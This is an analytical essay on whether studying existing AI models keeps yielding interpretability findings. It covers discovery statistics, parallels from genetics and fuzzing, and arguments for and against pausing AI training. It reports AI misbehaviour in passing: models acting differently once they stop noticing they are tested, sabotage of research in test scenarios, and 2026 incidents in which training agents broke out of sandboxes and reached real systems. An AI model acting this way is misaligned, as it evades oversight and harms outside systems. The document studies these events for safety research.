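Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's testing, found that the effect of suppressing the model's awareness of being tested depended heavily on the test. In scenarios where the model could do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files when nobody would notice, suppression made it misbehave more often, but never more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11 percent of the time. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it misbehaved at most a few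 times, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40 percent. In a test about financial crimes, it never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of the model's good behavior. Its researchers thought it unlikely that their directions also contained something related to ethics, but they couldn't rule it out. They thought the steering might simply have made the model reason less well in one scenario. They did not understand the mechanism and suggested that circuit-finding methods might help explain it.

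The case strongly supports studying new models, since old ones lacked the behavior. It is weaker evidence against seeking deeper understanding, because the remaining questions are what the direction represents and why it has this effect. Sparse autoencoders were also more useful than Nanda implies. In a separate experiment with longer simulated conversations, one of the directions that increased several kinds of concerning behavior was an autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content.

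### When a company withdraws a model

Only Anthropic can repeat these experiments, because it has not released Sonnet 4.5's weights. Outside researchers can at most study how such a model responds to inputs, and only while its developer offers access. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it was ending access to Codex, a code-writing model that many published studies had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI agreed to keep the model available to them.

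When a company withdraws a closed model, outside research on it ends, no matter how much was left to learn. BERT and GPT-2 small don't have this problem because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using them. Most researchers who switch to the newest commercial models therefore can't examine them closely and may soon lose access to them.

### Leo Gao's reply

Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's study of weight-sparse models, replied to Google DeepMind's post four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that the most advanced future systems will probably be very different from current ones, so researchers need knowledge that will still apply to them. He also argued that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. He compared practical methods to fixing broken software by switching settings until the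 problem goes away.

He also argued that researchers can measure progress toward full understanding. They can write an explanation of when a feature should be active, replace the feature's real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see how much worse the model performs. They can also apply stricter tests of a circuit's faithfulness.

Every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests that Gao and his colleagues could devise, so they used weaker tests. Gao saw the zeros as room for improvement. They are good evidence that nobody has fully explained these networks, but researchers can't tell which method is getting closer from a test on which they all score zero.

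As evidence of progress, Gao pointed out that his group's sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks roughly as complex as the John and Mary one, far fewer than the 2022 circuit contains. But the group trained those models to be readable, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone has become better at explaining GPT-2 small.

Gao then described an incentive problem that applies to any heavily studied model. As tests get stricter, a researcher may have to work much harder to find a circuit that looks no more impressive than an older one, which leaves little incentive to write the paper. He thought the field should give more credit for rigor. If he is right, publications about a model could decline just when its existing explanations most need checking. The corrections to the John and Mary circuit show that some researchers still check older explanations, though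 many of those papers also introduced a new method.

### The debate that followed

One commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, even in principle. The commenter argued that a person can't keep all of its detail in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. The commenter had once hoped for good approximate arguments, but self-repair and negative heads made those difficult too. The commenter still liked most of the research Gao described and thought much of it more likely to apply to future systems.

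Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to a weakness of practical methods. Developers who use an internal signal of bad behavior to improve a model may hide the signal without fixing the behavior. A deeper understanding might let them find and correct the cause. The commenter considered a research program promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with AI doing much of it.

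A third proposed going back to one-layer models and understanding them completely before moving on to two layers and then four. This is almost the opposite of Google DeepMind's advice to reconsider an exploratory project after about two weeks.

People also disagreed about whether current models are good substitutes for future ones. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post noted that researchers can get some models to reveal secrets by writing the first words of the answer. This may work only because today's models don't expect it. The commenter preferred to train a model to expect the trick and then test whether it still worked. If researchers can give an existing model the property they care about, a newer model is not always a better proxy.

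*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) objected to making practical problems the main guide to research. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, told the story of Galileo, who improved the telescope and used it to show Venetian senators distant ships. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no practical use at the time, and saw moons around Jupiter. Bau revised the passage after a reader replied that Galileo had been trying to settle a major scientific question and was not idly curious.

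Bau wanted to encourage long-term science in general and did not argue for keeping to old models. But in his example, Galileo used a new instrument, the telescope, to see the shadows of craters on the moon, which people had already watched for thousands of years.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had anticipated this objection. They disagreed about how much open-ended work the field needs, but agreed that some people should do it. They thought too many already did, because researchers enjoy it, but found it hard to tell whether too many people were working on full reverse engineering in particular.

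### Why geneticists study the same genes

Biologists, by contrast, tend to keep studying the same genes. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that most research on human genes concentrates on about 2,000 of some 19,000. The 16 percent of genes that scientists had written about by 1991 still accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

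Importance seems to explain only part of a gene's popularity. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait, but received about 13 times as much attention. A statistical model could predict a gene's popularity fairly well from 15 basic properties, such as its length and how much of its protein cells make. Many of these properties had made genes easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s.

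Researchers kept focusing on well-known genes even after new instruments let them measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Richardson and colleagues, in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked at 148 studies that made such measurements. Together the studies found 18,295 genes whose activity changed, but their titles or abstracts named only 161 of these, mostly ones that were already well known. Later papers that cited the studies named 692.

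Researchers may avoid obscure genes because they expect papers about them to have less impact, but across biomedicine, papers about less studied genes have tended to receive more citations since 2001. Richardson and colleagues found no clear citation gain or loss for the large surveys themselves. One of the best predictors of whether a paper highlighted a gene was whether other laboratories had already made a ready-to-use piece of DNA for working with it.

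GPT-2 small has a similar advantage because it has published circuits and ready-made autoencoders, so a steady flow of papers about it is poor evidence that it is still the best model to study for new discoveries. The comparison is imperfect because a well-known gene may matter to patients for decades, while few people now use GPT-2 small for anything except research.

### Exhausted or abandoned

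Research on BERT seems to have declined because researchers turned to models that could do more, and a new community arrived that knew little of the earlier work. Research on InceptionV1 also slowed for several years after the Circuits thread ended in 2021, but Gorton then got new results by applying sparse autoencoders to it. Someone counting papers in 2022 could have wrongly concluded that there was nothing left to learn from the model.

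Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority is more informative than either case, because the team had first tried them on practical tasks. The decision is evidence of falling returns from a method. The team objects to GPT-2 small because findings from it may not apply to advanced models, which could be true even if the model still has many undiscovered circuits.

To find out whether there is more to learn from BERT, researchers could start by repeating some of the best-known studies of it with sparse autoencoders and the stricter circuit tests developed since 2020. The weights are still available, and BERT is small enough that the experiments would need little compute.

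## When the study of a fixed system stops yielding

Research on BERT declined without anyone showing that the model had run out of things to find. A simple mathematical model helps to separate a lack of effort from a lack of findings. Suppose that researchers using a particular method come across finding *i* about *r*ᵢ times a year, counting repeats. The chance that they have seen it at least once after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*r*ᵢ*t*), and adding up these chances gives the discovery curve:

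*expected total* = Σ (1 − *e*^(−*r*ᵢ*t*))

A hypothetical system might have 100 easy findings, each of which turns up once a year on average, and 1,000 hard ones, each of which turns up once a century. Researchers would make about 73 discoveries in the first year, 33 in the second and only 11 in the fifth. After five years they would have about 148 findings, and the curve of total discoveries would look nearly flat, though about 950 findings would remain. If a new tool then made each hard finding turn up once every five years on average, researchers would make about 173 discoveries in the sixth year, more than in the first five years combined. Doubling the number of researchers instead would yield only about 19 that year.

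If the target had contained only the easy findings, the fifth year would have produced roughly one discovery instead of 11. If discoveries continue at a slow, steady rate after the early rush, many hard findings therefore probably remain. A halt in discoveries is weaker evidence that few remain, because 1,000 findings that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up in a given year would add only one discovery a decade.

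Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2017), in *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery*, work out a similar curve by treating discoveries as coupons that a collector draws at random. They also give each discovery a value. If the most valuable discoveries are also the easiest to make, the total value levels off sooner than the number of discoveries.

### What repeated findings reveal

In practice nobody knows the rates. But Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new:

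*chance of something new* ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of observations so far, including repeats, and *f*₁ is the number of things seen exactly once. After five years, the researchers in the invented example would have made about 550 observations, with about 51 findings seen only once. The estimate is 51/550, or 9.3 percent. At 110 observations a year, that gives about ten discoveries in the sixth year without the new tool, which agrees with the full calculation.

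The naturalist Alexander Corbet had a similar problem in the 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. According to *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017), he had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. Good and Toulmin later devised a formula that alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 and so on) to predict how many new species a second trip of the same length would find.

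Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes forecasts of how many new species a second trip will find from estimates of how many species exist. The forecasts work well if the second trip is no longer than the first. For longer trips, the Good-Toulmin formula soon becomes too erratic to use, and forecasts far ahead need an assumption about how common the rare species are.

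Estimating the total is harder still. A standard formula adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of findings already seen, where *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. In the invented example, it gives a total of about 283, but the true total is 1,100. Most of the findings seen exactly twice are easy ones, so the formula undercounts the hard ones.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, tried these estimates on a fuzzer, a program that looks for flaws in other software by running it on millions of randomly altered inputs. The fuzzer tested one fixed image-processing program, and each new path through that program's code counted as a discovery. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of finding a new path. After 24 hours, the chance was below 1 in a million. By then the fuzzer had found roughly 5,100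 paths, an estimated 98 percent of the total. But after a week it had found 5,392, more than the total estimated at 24 hours.

These estimates also apply only to the tool that made the observations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic later reported that Mozilla had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as a previous Claude model had found two versions earlier.

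The Good-Turing estimate would be difficult to apply to the history of research on the worm or GPT-2 small, because journals publish discoveries but seldom record how often each one was repeated. Researchers could produce these data for a frozen network by training many sparse autoencoders from different random seeds and counting the features that appear in only one of them. However, if the autoencoders divide a continuous property such as curve angle slightly differently each time, the count would make the network look inexhaustible.

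### Is discovery getting harder in general?

In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2009) looked at asteroids, mammals and chemical elements, whose discoveries are easy to count. Big asteroids and mammals are presumably easier to find than small ones, and light elements easier than heavy ones, so Arbesman used size to measure ease of discovery and tracked the average size of each year's finds.

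| Discoveries | Period | Yearly fall in ease | Time to halve | Variation the curve explains (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1802–2008 | 2.5% | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammals | 1760–2003 | 2.5% | 27 years | 31% |
| Elements | 1669–2006 | 0.7% | 93 years | 35% |

Discovery did not slow down as it became harder. Biologists kept describing about 250 new mammals a decade, chemists added about four elements a decade, and astronomers found asteroids at a growing rate. Arbesman argues that the pace of discovery is the product of effort and ease, and that effort grew enough to make up for the decline in ease.

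The fit is good only for asteroids, and size is a questionable measure even for them. Better telescopes reveal smaller asteroids, so the average size of new finds would fall even if plenty of large ones remained undiscovered. Arbesman also notes that most mammals are small, so their average could fall because the species left to find were mostly small.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known case that research is becoming less productive. They defined research productivity by a simple equation:

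*growth rate* = *research productivity* × *number of researchers*

The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35 percent a year for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth per researcher therefore fell by about 7 percent a year. Crop yields also grew steadily, while research on them grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the crop.

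One objection is that researchers also worked on other goals, such as drought resistance. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economics writer Matt Clancy doubts that this could explain the whole decline, because the share of corn research aimed at higher yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenge the conclusion more directly. They followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen, while firms' growth after accounting for their patents had declined. The rise in patents does not seem to come only from firms patenting smaller ideas. The magazine Asterisk, describing an earlier version of the study, reports that the number of patents per dollar also rose among patents that differed from earlier ones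 and resembled later ones, roughly tripling since 1977.

Another objection, which matters more for fixed targets, is that the equation measures growth in percentages, so a cook who invents one recipe a year seems less productive with 100 recipes than with 10. Clancy replies that economists' models already allow for this, because researchers in a growing economy also get better equipment. That defense is reasonable for chips and crops, which people keep redesigning. But a biologist who each year worked out what one more worm neuron does would also show falling productivity by this measure, despite making discoveries at a constant rate. The results of Bloom and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about how soon a fixed target stops yielding discoveries.

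### The cases side by side

The dates below are approximate, and nobody has counted the researchers for most of these targets.

| Target | Researchers | First burst | Slowdown | What renewed the yield | Where the tool came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Perhaps 5 to 10, later mostly individuals | 2018–2021 | 2021–2024 | Sparse autoencoders | Small language models |
| BERT | Authors of well over 100 studies by 2020 | 2018–2020 | Early 2020s | No clear revival | None |
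| GPT-2 small | Many small teams | 2022–2024 | Fewer new behaviors after 2024 | Study of the model's errors | Mostly GPT-2 small itself |
| Pythia | Many small teams | From 2023 | None clear | New measurements, repeated training | Pythia and other models |
| Tiny arithmetic networks | A few small teams | From 2023 | None clear | New mathematical explanations | Mathematics and retrained networks |
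| Worm behavior | A small group, then a large field | 1985–1993 | 1990s, mainly for interneurons | Optogenetics, imaging, NeuroPAL | Algae, jellyfish and the worm itself |
| Fruit fly | Morgan's group, then a large field | 1910s | By the 1940s | Embryo screens, inserted genes | Flies, yeast and other organisms |
| Yeast gene functions | More people than yeast has genes | Late 1990s | Since about 2000 | No clear revival | None |
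| *E. coli* gene functions | No count | No yearly figures | About 1,600 genes unexplained in 2019 and 2026 | No clear revival | None |

Research on InceptionV1 slowed for three years before it recovered, and research on the fly slowed for decades, so a few slow years are weak evidence that a system is exhausted. Not every system recovered, though. Yeast biologists gained robots, computer models and a huge store of data on deletion strains, but they have not yet returned to the pace of the late 1990s. The sample probably overrepresents recoveries as well, because people are more likely to write about a system that rewarded further study than about one that researchers dropped for good.

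Two of the revivals also depended partly on new questions. The fly became valuable again when biologists wanted to know how genes shape an embryo. Researchers learned more about GPT-2 small by studying sentences it got wrong, mostly with existing methods. The discovery model leaves this out because its list of possible findings is fixed, and new questions add to that list.

### Did the new tools need new targets?

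Sparse autoencoders are the most important test, because they reopened a network from 2014 and came from research on newer ones. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly with the Pythia models that have 70 million and 410 million weights. They trained each autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible:

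*loss* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α* Σ|*c*ⱼ|

Here *x* is the model's activity, *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and *c*ⱼ is the activity of feature *j*. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. The coefficient *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

The resulting features were, on average, easier to interpret than single neurons, random directions or the output of two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. The researchers also tried the John and Mary task on the larger model. They had to change fewer autoencoder features than components from one of the older methods to make the model behave as if the sentence named a different person.

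This work didn't require a model newer than GPT-2 small. The smaller Pythia model has about half as many weights as GPT-2 small, and the mathematical idea was much older than either. Cunningham and colleagues trace it to sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field described in a 1997 paper about the brain's primary visual cortex. In the 2010s, other researchers used related methods to split the fixed vectors that represent words into simpler meanings. In one such analysis, "apple" was a mixture of meanings including dessert, organism, fruit and mobile technology.

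Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, had done closely related work on BERT in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They froze the weights of a 12-layer model and expressed its activity as combinations of a few learned directions. One direction responded to "left" in the sense of departing, as in "he left the building". By the fourth layer, the strength of this direction alone distinguished "left" as a verb from its other uses about as well as a BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech. The scores were 96.5 and 96.3 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall. Another direction unexpectedly responded to measurements followed by a conversion, such as inches and then centimeters.

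The precursor shows that an autoencoder-like tool could work on BERT before most researchers had stopped studying it. Building one for InceptionV1 was also technically possible. Gorton needed only modest changes to the method, such as sampling strong activity more often because most positions in an image produce little activity.

A newer model did help, but only in judging the features. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each feature, then scored the feature by how well a language model could predict from the description where it would be active. This let them cover far more features than people could inspect. Gorton, however, judged the features in InceptionV1 by looking at images.

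Even so, researchers might have taken longer to develop the tool if everyone had stayed with InceptionV1. The Circuits team already suspected in 2020 that superposition was hiding features, but many who later worked on the problem joined the field after it had turned to language models. A new target can attract the people who build a tool, even when the tool would also work on the old one.

The other tools mostly fit the same pattern. Wang and colleagues developed path patching on GPT-2 small, and it later helped explain that model's errors. The programs that guarantee how accurately a tiny network combines permutations came from work on those same networks. In biology, the light-sensitive switches used in worm neurons came from algae and the glowing proteins from jellyfish, while biologists made the NeuroPAL labels for the worm itself. Fly researchers borrowed GAL4 from yeast and RNA interference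 from worms. None of the species that supplied the borrowed tools was a newer or more advanced target.

The clearest exceptions are AI tools. AlphaFold predicted the protein shapes that gave biologists new clues about the minimal cell, and Claude Mythos Preview found the old flaws in FFmpeg and OpenBSD. Each tool required training a more capable model, and longer study of its target could not have produced it.

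### Telling the causes of a slowdown apart

A target can be genuinely exhausted, at least for a narrow question. Arbesman gives the example of the major organs of the human body, the last of which, the parathyroid gland, Ivar Sandström identified in people in 1880. ARC's explanation of its 10-parameter network comes close too. A sign of exhaustion is that different methods keep finding the same things. If two teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ items and *m* of these are the same, a rough estimate of the total is:

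*total* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If two teams each find 100 features and 95 are the same, they have probably found nearly all the features there are. If only five are the same, the estimated total is 2,000. These estimates are reliable only if the teams don't tend to miss the same features. The ACDC program and the original search for the John and Mary circuit found largely the same parts, but both used the same kind of sentence, and neither found the parts that explain most of the model's errors.

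If weak tools are the cause of the slowdown, the old method should mostly repeat earlier findings while much of the target's behavior remains unexplained. A new method should then bring a burst of discoveries without a similar increase in staff. InceptionV1 fits this description well. A few researchers working mostly alone found features that the larger team had missed, though they relied on that team's tests to recognize them. The microprocessor study is an even clearer case.

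If discoveries slow only because fewer people are studying a system, the number of findings per hour of work should stay the same. BERT may be such a case, but nobody has measured the hours. Yeast probably isn't, since the number of papers kept rising while fewer genes appeared in the literature for the first time. Adding people can also produce surprisingly few extra findings. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used data from nearly 300 programs to study the effect of giving a fuzzer more machines. Twice as many machines found the known flaws in half the time, but finding each additional flaw within a fixed time required roughly doubling the number of machines again.

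This is much worse than in the invented example, where doubling the staff nearly doubled the yield in the sixth year because all the hard findings were equally hard. If difficulty varies over a very wide range, each doubling of effort reaches only the next, slightly harder group of findings. Research teams may do better because people, unlike fuzzers, can change their approach when they get stuck. The result still suggests that hiring more people to apply the same method would help little once the easy findings are gone.

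Finally, a field may seem stuck because its researchers expect too much of an explanation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say we understand a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets us predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. These two requirements are very different. Researchers can meet the second by adding a single direction to a model's activity to make it refuse harmless requests, but they cannot predict everything the model will write.

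If the number of fully explained parts has stopped growing because the standard for a full explanation is too strict, practical uses of the findings should keep improving anyway, and loosening the standard slightly should clear much of the backlog without new experiments. The *E. coli* counts show a moderate effect of loosening the standard, since they depend partly on what researchers accept as knowing a gene's function. Even the most lenient count leaves almost a third of the genome unexplained, so the choice of standard accounts for only part of what remains unknown.

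## What a pause spent studying existing models could deliver

If AI companies stopped training stronger models, researchers who now switch to newer models would have to keep studying the strongest existing ones for as long as the halt lasted, much as worm biologists have stayed with the worm. Supporters of a pause expect researchers to use the time to catch up, while opponents expect the work to stall or to produce knowledge that is out of date as soon as training resumes.

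### The argument for catching up

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the foundation Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, thought researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment by studying the best models of the day. He also thought nobody could rule out catastrophic risks from a modestly larger model. If everyone had shared his views, he wrote, the world would have paused until it was clear how to go somewhat further at negligible risk. It might have paused again soon afterward, and the pauses could have added up to decades. He was much less sure about a partial pause, such as one that only some countries joined.

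A 2026 proposal would have AI advance in steps, with a pause after each step until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing systems. The rationale is that if progress were steady, even if slow, the most complex systems in use might always be more complex than any that people understand.

Deciding when a halt of this kind should end is difficult. ARC could not meet its own standard of explanation for a network with 432 weights, so under that standard the first halt would have no foreseeable end. If predicting and controlling a few important behaviors is enough, the halt might be short, but researchers would still not know how most of the model works.

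Other proposals would also give researchers more time with existing models, though that is not their main purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research but keep current AI available. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

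Some supporters also expect a pause to bring in more researchers. They expect that outside groups would soon have models as good as today's best, and that companies would have a commercial reason to make those models safer. Outside access would matter a great deal for interpretability, because only Anthropic can currently look inside a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5. That access depends on companies sharing their weights or on others catching up, and a strict limit on training would prevent others from catching up.

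### Belrose's objection and the years before GPT-3

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would damage alignment research. Researchers make progress by trying an idea on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought developers could already align those models fairly well, so researchers would have few new failures to learn from.

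As evidence, Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when people working on alignment had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran an occasional toy experiment. In Belrose's account, this work contributed little at best and left the field with several misleading ideas. Belrose predicted that a pause would bring another such period, in which plausible but false speculations would become entrenched because nobody could test them.

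One weakness of the comparison is that researchers in those years lacked a capable model, whereas researchers in a pause would have every model trained so far. Belrose's description also fits the theorists of the time better than it fits interpretability researchers. The Circuits team was then studying InceptionV1 and many others were studying BERT, and both groups could test their ideas on those networks.

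Belrose's main point has held up better. If the world had paused at GPT-4, nobody could have run the 2025 experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, because earlier models didn't show that behavior clearly enough. A pause limits researchers to studying the failures of existing models. By late 2026 models had shown far more failures than in 2023, including breaking into outside systems during tests, so a pause that began now would leave much more to study.

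This is one reason some people prefer a conditional pause, which would begin only when a model passed a set threshold of dangerous ability. Researchers would then have stronger models to study than if the pause had begun earlier. But those models would also be closer to causing harm, and tests would have to detect in time that a model had passed the threshold.

Supporters of an immediate pause reply that it is reversible. If researchers found that they could learn nothing more without stronger models, they say, companies could slowly resume training. Companies could do so, but researchers would need some way to recognize that they had reached that point, and a few years of slow progress would not be enough to show it.

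### Jet engines and propeller planes

A related objection compares alignment research during a pause to trying to make a Boeing 787's jet engines more reliable by working only on propeller planes from the Second World War. Some of what engineers learned would carry over, but they would never see the problems specific to jets.

One person who makes this comparison adds a rough calculation. Suppose that a safety method has a 25 percent chance of failing with each new generation of models. If the failures are independent, the chance that it still works after *n* generations is:

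*chance of surviving* = 0.75ⁿ

This gives 42 percent after three generations and 24 percent after five. Researchers would therefore have to check the method on each new generation, which they can't do while training is halted.

The 25 percent figure is invented, and the evidence on transfer suggests that the real figure varies with the kind of finding. Refusal directions have carried over between models much better than interventions on particular attention heads. The loss also depends on how many new generations of models follow the pause, not on how long the pause lasts. If one new generation followed, and the step to it was the same size, ten years of study would lose no more than one year would.

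Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals would let chip development continue. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it would be 16 times higher after a decade. Companies that resumed training all at once could then train a model much less like the ones researchers had studied. Resuming gradually would reduce this problem, but Belrose doubted that governments would manage it.

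Nobody has fully explained even GPT-2 small, so there is plenty left to learn about existing language models. In terms of the analogy, engineers haven't yet made the propeller planes safe. Their techniques usually work, but occasionally a plane comes down and nobody fully understands why. It therefore seems premature to complain that the available planes are too simple. But the lessons from them still might not apply to jets, which was the original objection.

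### Six weeks, one year and ten years

In a six-week pause, researchers could do little more than apply the tools they already have. They could still get useful results, such as finding a refusal direction or explaining a simple circuit. Harder targets take longer than people expect, as the curve detectors did. Researchers would be unlikely to develop a new method unless it was nearly finished before the pause.

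A year would also allow time for corrections, which have been as important as the original findings. The coset explanation of how tiny networks combine permutations was corrected in less than a year. New tools are harder to schedule. About three years passed between the Circuits team's suspicion that superposition was hiding features and the spread of sparse autoencoders. A one-year pause could easily fall between two such advances, and the easier findings could run out before the next tool arrived.

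In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls for slowing AI development so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping with the research.

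If safety requires a nearly complete explanation of a large model, the history of interpretability supports Lifland's view. Researchers were still finding important parts of the John and Mary circuit after four years, in a model that is tiny by current standards. But Amodei's case also rests on improvements to security and monitoring, which companies can make without such an explanation.

Researchers could develop several new tools in ten years. These might restart discovery each time it slowed, as sparse autoencoders did for InceptionV1, or they might fail to, as new equipment has so far failed to do for yeast genes. During a long pause, researchers would have no stronger model to move to, which would remove one common reason for abandoning a model. But a long pause could also drive people out of the field if investors lost interest.

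Facts about individual models would probably lose value first. By the tenth year, few people might care what each attention head in a 2026 model does, unless the model was still widely used. General principles would stay useful longer, but finding them requires comparing models, and often retraining small ones with different seeds or data. A limit on the scale of training, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, could allow retraining experiments the size of Pythia, but a ban on all training would stop these experiments, which are among the most productive kinds of research.

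Work on methods could mostly continue, since few methods have required a stronger model. But a general pause would hold back research tools that are themselves advanced AI systems, such as a successor to AlphaFold.

### AI systems as the research staff

These estimates assume that people do most of the work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

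If AI sped up the study of existing models by the factor METR estimates for AI progress in general, a one-year pause would contain about 20 months of research at the old pace. Interpretability may benefit less, however. A company can easily tell whether a change to training made a model better, but it is much harder to tell whether an explanation of a circuit is right. The agent that seemed to rediscover the John and Mary circuit could also recite it from memory, so it may have recalled the circuit rather than discovered it.

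Faster research would exhaust the easy findings sooner. In the invented example with 100 easy findings and 1,000 hard ones, ten times as much labor would produce ten years' worth of discoveries, about 195, in the first year and only about 86 in the second. The productive period would be shorter in calendar time, although the researchers would still be learning much faster than before the labor increased.

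AI could lengthen the productive period if it also invented new methods, but there is little evidence on this for interpretability. More labor with the same tools can have poor returns, as the experiments with fuzzers showed.

Some people think AI labor makes the length of a pause less important than who runs it. On this view, the main limits would be how capable a model the managers could safely trust and whether people could understand its findings. Good management might then speed up safety research more than tenfold, while making a pause ten times longer would take immense diplomatic effort. One proponent gives invented figures for three successive models, each faster than the last and more likely to cause an existential catastrophe while it works. The last two columns of the table below apply these figures to a project that would take 40 years without AI.

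| Speedup | Risk per year | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

With these numbers, finishing in one year instead of four raises the risk about sixfold. The length of the pause therefore still matters, because a longer one lets the managers use the slower, safer model.

Another participant in the same discussion would rather have one year with an AI close to superintelligence than a hundred years with AI held at its current level. This is a version of Belrose's objection, since a pause would also stop the researchers' AI assistants from improving. But the assistant would be most useful when people were least able to check its work, and it might even sabotage research into models like itself.

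### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its training twice. The first halt lasted two weeks and affected some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to July, and OpenAI gave details on August 18. Kahn (2026) reported that the company had also added security controls after its AI hacked the startup Hugging Face.

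The second halt followed an incident on September 20. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further for weaknesses. The halt ended on October 1.

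The stated purpose of the pause was containment. It made existing models harder to study in one respect, because OpenAI suspended evaluations of the most capable ones. Work that needed neither training nor tools, such as examining a model's internal activity, could presumably go on. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the public versions of ChatGPT were unaffected and that OpenAI would not restart the affected run. OpenAI instead planned a new run with more measures to keep the model from straying from its task, although the old run had already penalized such escapes.

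Anthropic had meanwhile reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems. 北京商报 reports that the company responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing nonessential training. The discovery came before the pause, from old records that Anthropic could have searched at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that companies also had to use the time to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

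On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced a longer delay, although it also calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

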